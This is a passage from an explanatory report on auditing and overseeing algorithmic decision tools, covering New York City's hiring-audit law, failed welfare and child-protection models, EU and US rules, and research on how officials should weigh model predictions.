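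### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data from actual use. One auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. These figures don't measure how a tool treats real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, while 75% used records of actual use.

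Even when an audit uses real records, employers can pool their data with other users of the same tool, so the audit on a company's website may contain little about that company's own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined. The figure fell to 28% when they spread those applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

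The audits exposed some disparities. Just over half included at least one reported ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Most employers have published neither an audit report nor the required notice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

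The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that employers defer to heavily. It applies when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company needs an audit if it gives a score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it weighs all three equally and never lets the score overrule the interviews. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and outsiders can't see how they weigh a score. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores raises a similar difficulty, since a credit agency's duties depend on how closely lenders follow its scores.

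The city has done little to check compliance with the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the calls the auditors made to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. City staff also hadn't consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations.

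According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised better handling of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

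Better enforcement would produce more audits of the same kind, because none of the promised changes would require an employer to show that its scores predict job performance. Lawmakers elsewhere have also concentrated on discrimination and disclosure. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

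The city has a similar gap in its knowledge of its own software. A separate state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so nobody can audit a tool that an agency hasn't reported.

### Tools that failed in Amsterdam and Illinois

Before relying on Smart Check, a model designed to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for errors or fraud, Amsterdam tested it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank in their tests.

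In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications, and it was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

Illinois's child protection agency bought software that sent staff alerts about children at risk of death or serious injury, and discovered the software's problems after staff were already receiving its predictions. In *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* (2017), the Chicago Tribune reported that the software had given more than 4,100 children a risk of at least 90%, and 369 of them a risk of 100%. Children had also died in cases where it gave little warning. The agency's director ended the contract because the software wasn't predicting the bad cases.

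A few missed deaths are weak evidence against a model, because even a good one will miss some rare events. The probabilities were much stronger evidence, because if they had been right, at least 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered injury. The agency could have compared that number with its own records before sending any alerts.

Amsterdam's pilot covered three of the four checks. It used local and current applications, compared the model with caseworkers, and showed whom the model would have sent for investigation. If the city had stopped at the developers' tests, it would have believed it had fixed the bias. The pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have deferred to the model over several years, because the city never used it for that long.

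### Ending a tool and changing how staff use it

Evidence of poor performance has ended other tools. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after the outside study and news reports, and Chicago's police dropped their list of people at risk while the city's inspector general was reviewing it. Wang and colleagues say many systems shut down after researchers or journalists revealed how well they worked. These examples don't show how often audits have this effect, since a tool that survives a bad audit attracts less attention.

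Most tools are neither good enough to follow automatically nor bad enough to discard. To affect decisions made with these tools, an audit would have to change how much weight staff give the score. There is little direct evidence that audits do this.

The closest evidence comes from Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters with a more accurate AI followed it more often than those with a weaker one. Both groups knew how accurate their tool was, but the tools themselves also differed, so the information alone may not explain the gap. In another field experiment, loan officers made better decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI system, though they were responding to a prompt to think harder rather than to an audit result.

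Rules may change behaviour more than information does. Kentucky's legislature made judges noticeably more lenient by attaching a recommendation to a score without changing the score's formula. An agency that learns its tool is weak might accomplish more by removing a default recommendation than by sending staff a report. It could test this by giving the audit results to a random half of its offices, removing the default in a random half of each group, and comparing decisions and outcomes.

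### Duties under European and American rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and several kinds of policing. The Act sets no minimum AUC and doesn't require developers to compare a system with a simple rule or with unaided staff. A developer could therefore accurately report how well a model predicts arrests, even if a police force wants to predict crime.

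Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system automatically. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't mention the opposite error of giving a good prediction too little weight. It also assumes that awareness helps, which Green's review of oversight policies gives reason to doubt, because people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong.

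The Act is stricter than New York's law in one respect. If a system on its high-risk list profiles people, it counts as high-risk however little weight its score carries, so an employer can't avoid the Act's duties by calling the score just one factor among several.

As passed, the EU AI Act's accuracy and oversight rules for uses such as hiring, credit and policing were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, which would give developers up to 16 more months to comply.

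American federal agencies have separate duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, and the tests must reflect the results they expect in practice. They must also assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

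These duties come closer to a validity audit than New York's do, because they require testing for the intended use and continued monitoring. But "a principal basis" again makes the duties depend on how far officials defer to the tool, and the agency judges that for itself. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, not the county hotlines, city police forces and private employers responsible for most of the tools in the earlier sections.

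### Can an audit make a weak tool look strong?

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a narrow audit to make broad claims. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and coloured every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no case of that auditor failing a tool.

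A validity figure can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues criticise a paper on HireVue's tools for claiming, without evidence, that an AUC above 0.60 shows a model can separate two groups "fairly well". An official who hears that a tool has passed a scientific audit may stop looking for its mistakes, and an agency may cite the audit when someone complains. People could then defer to a weak tool more than they did before it was tested.

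Supporters of audits can reply that vendors make strong claims with or without them, and that published results give outsiders something to check. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the random scores and missing data only because the law had forced companies to publish their results. New York's auditors have also reported many ratios that their clients presumably wanted to keep private.

Each argument is right about a different kind of audit. An audit that reports only a "pass" gives an official no way to judge how much weight a score deserves, and it makes misuse more likely. An audit is harder to present as a general endorsement if it reports how the model compared with caseworkers, on which cases, and for which outcome. An agency can make this harder still by stating before the test what result would lead it to drop the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a regulator keep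 every audit in one public place, which would also stop employers from overwriting old reports with new ones, as some have done in New York.

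## How to set the weight a prediction gets

How far an official should move towards a model's prediction depends on the model's accuracy, which a validity audit can measure, but also on her own accuracy and on whether she and the model tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### The best weight for a second opinion

Suppose a caseworker and a model both estimate how many months a jobseeker will take to find work, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. Call the variance of her errors s_h² and the variance of the model's errors s_m². Their covariance, c, is positive if the two tend to be wrong in the same direction. If she gives the model a weight of w and her own estimate the rest, the error variance of the combined estimate is

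(1 − w)²s_h² + w²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)c.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (s_h² − c) ÷ (s_h² + s_m² − 2c).

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this rule to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of one month and the model's have a standard deviation of two. If the errors are independent, their covariance c is 0 and the model's prediction should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If she predicts four months and the model predicts nine, she should settle on five. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The numerator, 1 − c, is then zero, so she should stay at four.

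The model is equally accurate in both cases. In the second, it makes the same mistakes she does, on average, and adds some of its own, as it might if it read the same file less well than she did. The model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine how much weight it deserves.

An agency can estimate the weight from past cases by regressing the outcome minus the official's estimate on the model's estimate minus the official's. With yes-or-no outcomes, this takes a lot of data. If the outcome occurs in 10% of cases and the model's risk estimate typically differs from the official's by 10 percentage points, an agency with 900 cases could estimate the weight only to within about 0.2.

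Economic forecasters often do better with a simple average than with estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that an estimated weight can be further from the ideal than an equal split is. But an equal split suits forecasts of similar quality. In the example, it would have an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for the caseworker alone, even if the errors were independent. An agency with a weak model and little data should therefore keep the model's weight small.

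### Counting the same evidence twice

For a yes-or-no question, an official should add any new evidence the model provides to her own. But she may also add evidence she already had, counting it twice, as radiologists did when an AI had read the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this mistake makes people less accurate than they would be without the AI.

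The table applies a simple version of their model to an official who is right 84% of the time when working alone and an AI model that is right 76% of the time.

| Share of the model's evidence she already has | Accuracy if she treats it all as new | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% |
| 75% | 84% | 85% |
| 90% | 83% | 84% |

When most of the evidence overlaps, even using the model perfectly helps her very little, and using it carelessly does slight harm. Amin and colleagues conclude that it can be best to withhold a weak model from people who make this mistake.

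People can also give an AI too little weight, which lowers accuracy mainly when the model is good. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Giving it the ideal weight would have added about 2.6 points for users of the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, and almost nothing for users of the weaker one.

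### A score can help without any weight

A model that uses the same file as an official may add nothing to her own estimate but still save her attention. That may be why injuries fell in the Colorado trial in *Better Together?*, even though hotline teams with scores investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without scores.

The weighting formula treats the official's accuracy as fixed, but the model's score can change her accuracy by freeing her time. In the example with independent errors, giving the score the best weight cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.8. She would gain about as much if she ignored the score but used the time it saved to make her own typical error 11% smaller.

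A score can also make people try less hard. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judging whether statements were true made less effort when the AI was confident, though this did little harm to the quality of their own judgements.

### Two ways to misuse advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes good reliance from mere agreement by looking only at cases where an official's first judgement differs from the model's advice. It compares the official's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It then divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

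Suppose an official and a model disagree about 100 families. The model is correct for 80% of the 50 families with long records and 40% of the 50 with short ones.

| Approach | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keep the official's judgement | 40 |
| Always follow the model | 60 |
| Follow the model only for long records | 70 |
| Follow the model 70 times, in the best cases for it | 66 |
| Follow the model 70 times, at random | 54 |

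An official who follows the model in 70 randomly chosen cases makes 16 fewer right decisions than the ideal. Someone who followed it just as often but chose the cases well would get 66 right, four fewer than the ideal, so only four of the 16 are reliance loss. The other 12 are discrimination loss. Telling her that the model does badly on short records would help much more than telling her to trust it less.

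Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. The reanalysis may exaggerate what an ideal user could achieve, because its main method assumes the data show the best choice in every case. A more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

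Before showing anyone a score, an agency can also estimate how much it could improve decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) predicts outcomes once from people's decisions alone and once from those decisions plus the score, then compares the results of acting on each prediction. If the difference is small, either the score is uninformative or people already use the same information.

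### When people and AI together do best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
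|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |

In one study, people classified photos of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

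The experiments varied widely, so these averages are a poor forecast for any one agency. The baseline is also slightly too high, because luck can inflate the better side's score. But the pattern fits the evidence on bail, where most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have.

An update suggests that the problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI. Across 171 results, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. These combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it has little direct bearing on a points score for bail.

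*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows when officials using a model do better than either would alone. If officials always keep a judgement they share with the model, they beat the model only if their good overrides outnumber their bad ones, and they beat their own unaided record only if the model corrects them more often than it misleads them. An agency can count all four kinds of case. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found that a large advantage for the AI could stop doctors from correcting it.

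People and AI systems can be very accurate together if their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate.

### Asking for a judgement first

To calculate any of these measures, an agency needs officials to record a judgement before they see the score. This step has mixed effects on their decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which some participants predicted re-arrest with the AI's advice in view and others made a prediction before seeing it. Those who judged first came closer to the right level of reliance, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. If a score helps mainly by directing officials' attention, as it may have in Douglas County, asking for a judgement first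 could also lose much of that benefit. An agency could therefore ask for a first judgement in a random sample of cases and show the score at the start in the rest.

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, or making people reason about a case before they can see or accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, who had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. Cognitive forcing also takes time, and it would be a poor remedy for officials who already ignore a useful score.

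### Which scores to show

Hiding uninformative scores barely reduces accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence and used the results to design several policies, which they then tested. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people handled the remaining cases about equally well with or without its predictions. When people had to decide every case, a signal with only three levels worked about as well as exact probabilities.

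The researchers did not find that hiding uncertain predictions made people more accurate. The case for hiding them is stronger where people misuse them, as radiologists did. When an outcome is rare, an uninformative score is close to the base rate rather than to 50%. A child protection agency might show only scores well above or below the average risk, and leave out the middle scores that frustrated teams in Douglas County.

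The value of human involvement can also change as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, and the researchers estimated that with a leading 2026 model, people would add almost nothing to full automation. That estimate may not apply to predictions about families, because a model can look up answers when fact-checking but can't look up what will happen to a family.

### Defaults and overrides

A default recommendation decides the case when an official has nothing to add, so it should suit the average case it covers. Suppose 5.8% of the families a tool flags are affected, as are 1% of the families it doesn't flag. A default to investigate flagged families makes sense only if investigating an affected family does at least 16 times as much good as a needless investigation does harm. A default to dismiss the others makes sense unless that ratio of good to harm is above about 99. An agency that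 can't roughly estimate the ratio has no basis for either default.

The direction matters because defaults change decisions even when they add no information, as Kentucky's did. Spain's rule that police can raise a domestic violence rating but not lower it is reasonable if a missed attack is much worse than unneeded protection. But it prevents the police from learning when officers would have been right to lower a high rating.

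Where officials can override a score, the agency should log the score, the official's reason, the final decision and the outcome. The log could help it find officials who override well, as a minority of judges did in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues. The agency would need to log many overrides first, because with 50 it can estimate an official's success rate only to within about 14 percentage points. Some outcomes will also be missing, such as those of defendants whom judges jailed against a tool's advice.

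Requiring people to log their reasons only when they disagree with a prediction can discourage overrides. Some screeners in Allegheny County were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would make the burden more even.

### Withholding scores and setting a minimum

To find out what officials would have done if they had never seen a score, an agency has to withhold scores at random, as the Colorado county did, because logs can't show this. It should keep each family in the same group, with or without scores, if someone reports them again, and measure outcomes that officials don't control, such as hospital visits. It should also watch for officials who learn to guess the missing scores, as loan committees in Colombia apparently did within three months.

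Before a trial, nobody knows whether the score helps, so withholding it is not clearly unfair to the families who go without it. An agency that already has good evidence that the score helps could withhold only 10% of scores, but it would need 2.8 times as many cases as with an even split to measure the effect equally well.

The agency should also decide in advance when it would stop using the tool. It should keep the tool only if decisions made with the score are better than decisions made without it, or with a simple rule, by enough to justify the cost. AUC alone is a poor minimum because it doesn't measure how much a model adds to what officials already know, so a model with a low AUC may be more useful than one with a high AUC. The agency can calculate scores for several months without showing them to officials, estimate how much they could improve decisions, and drop the tool if the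 improvement is close to zero. It should demand more of a score that triggers a default than of one that staff use as a summary.

### Better predictions or more places

An accurate prediction does little good if the agency has no effective help to offer. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout. The study suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success, even though it accurately ranked them by risk.

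*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the gain from better predictions with the gain from helping more people. For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 families need help and an agency offers places to those with the highest scores.

| AUC | Places | Families in need who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 500 | 55 |
| 0.79 | 500 | 58 |
| 0.78 | 550 | 58 |
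| 0.82 | 500 | 68 |
| 0.78 | 720 | 68 |

Raising the AUC by 0.01 does as much good as adding 50 places, and raising it by 0.04 does as much as adding 220. The agency should choose whichever costs less, provided the help works, since otherwise neither is worth buying. Large gains in accuracy are hard to achieve for many life outcomes, so adding places will often be more realistic.

Scarcity also affects who gets help. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking, which gives a place to everyone in the highest-risk category before anyone in the next, with a system that reserves a share of places for each category. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. The highest-risk category contains 90 people from the first group and 10 from the second, and the next category contains 200 and 280. Under strict ranking with 580 places, 29% of each group gets help. With only 100 places, 9% of the first group and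 1% of the second get help, although nobody's score has changed.

When each category has a reserved share of places, cutting the number of places reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion, as long as no category had enough places for all its members. However, some places go to people at lower risk. Adding places would reduce this conflict between spreading cuts evenly and serving the people at highest risk, but a more accurate model might not.

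### Decisions that accuracy can't justify

Some critics think certain decisions shouldn't rest on predictions, no matter how accurate. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that risk scores distort ideas of just punishment. On this view, a sentence should reflect what someone did, and lengthening it because of a high risk score punishes them for crimes they haven't committed.

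Supporters reply that officials make predictions anyway. A judge must still estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and banning the score would leave her with a private guess that nobody can check. Supporters also point to the benefits. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ludwig and others, which argues that such tools can pay for themselves, making the return on the public money spent on them infinite.

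The reply works where the law requires officials to judge future risk, as it often does at bail hearings. It is much weaker where officials could decide on other grounds. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers, which agencies may allocate by categories that reflect local ties or health needs. Those rules may also be unfair, but they don't require predicting what an applicant will do. A legislature that wants sentences to depend only on the offence should give risk scores no weight in sentencing, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.
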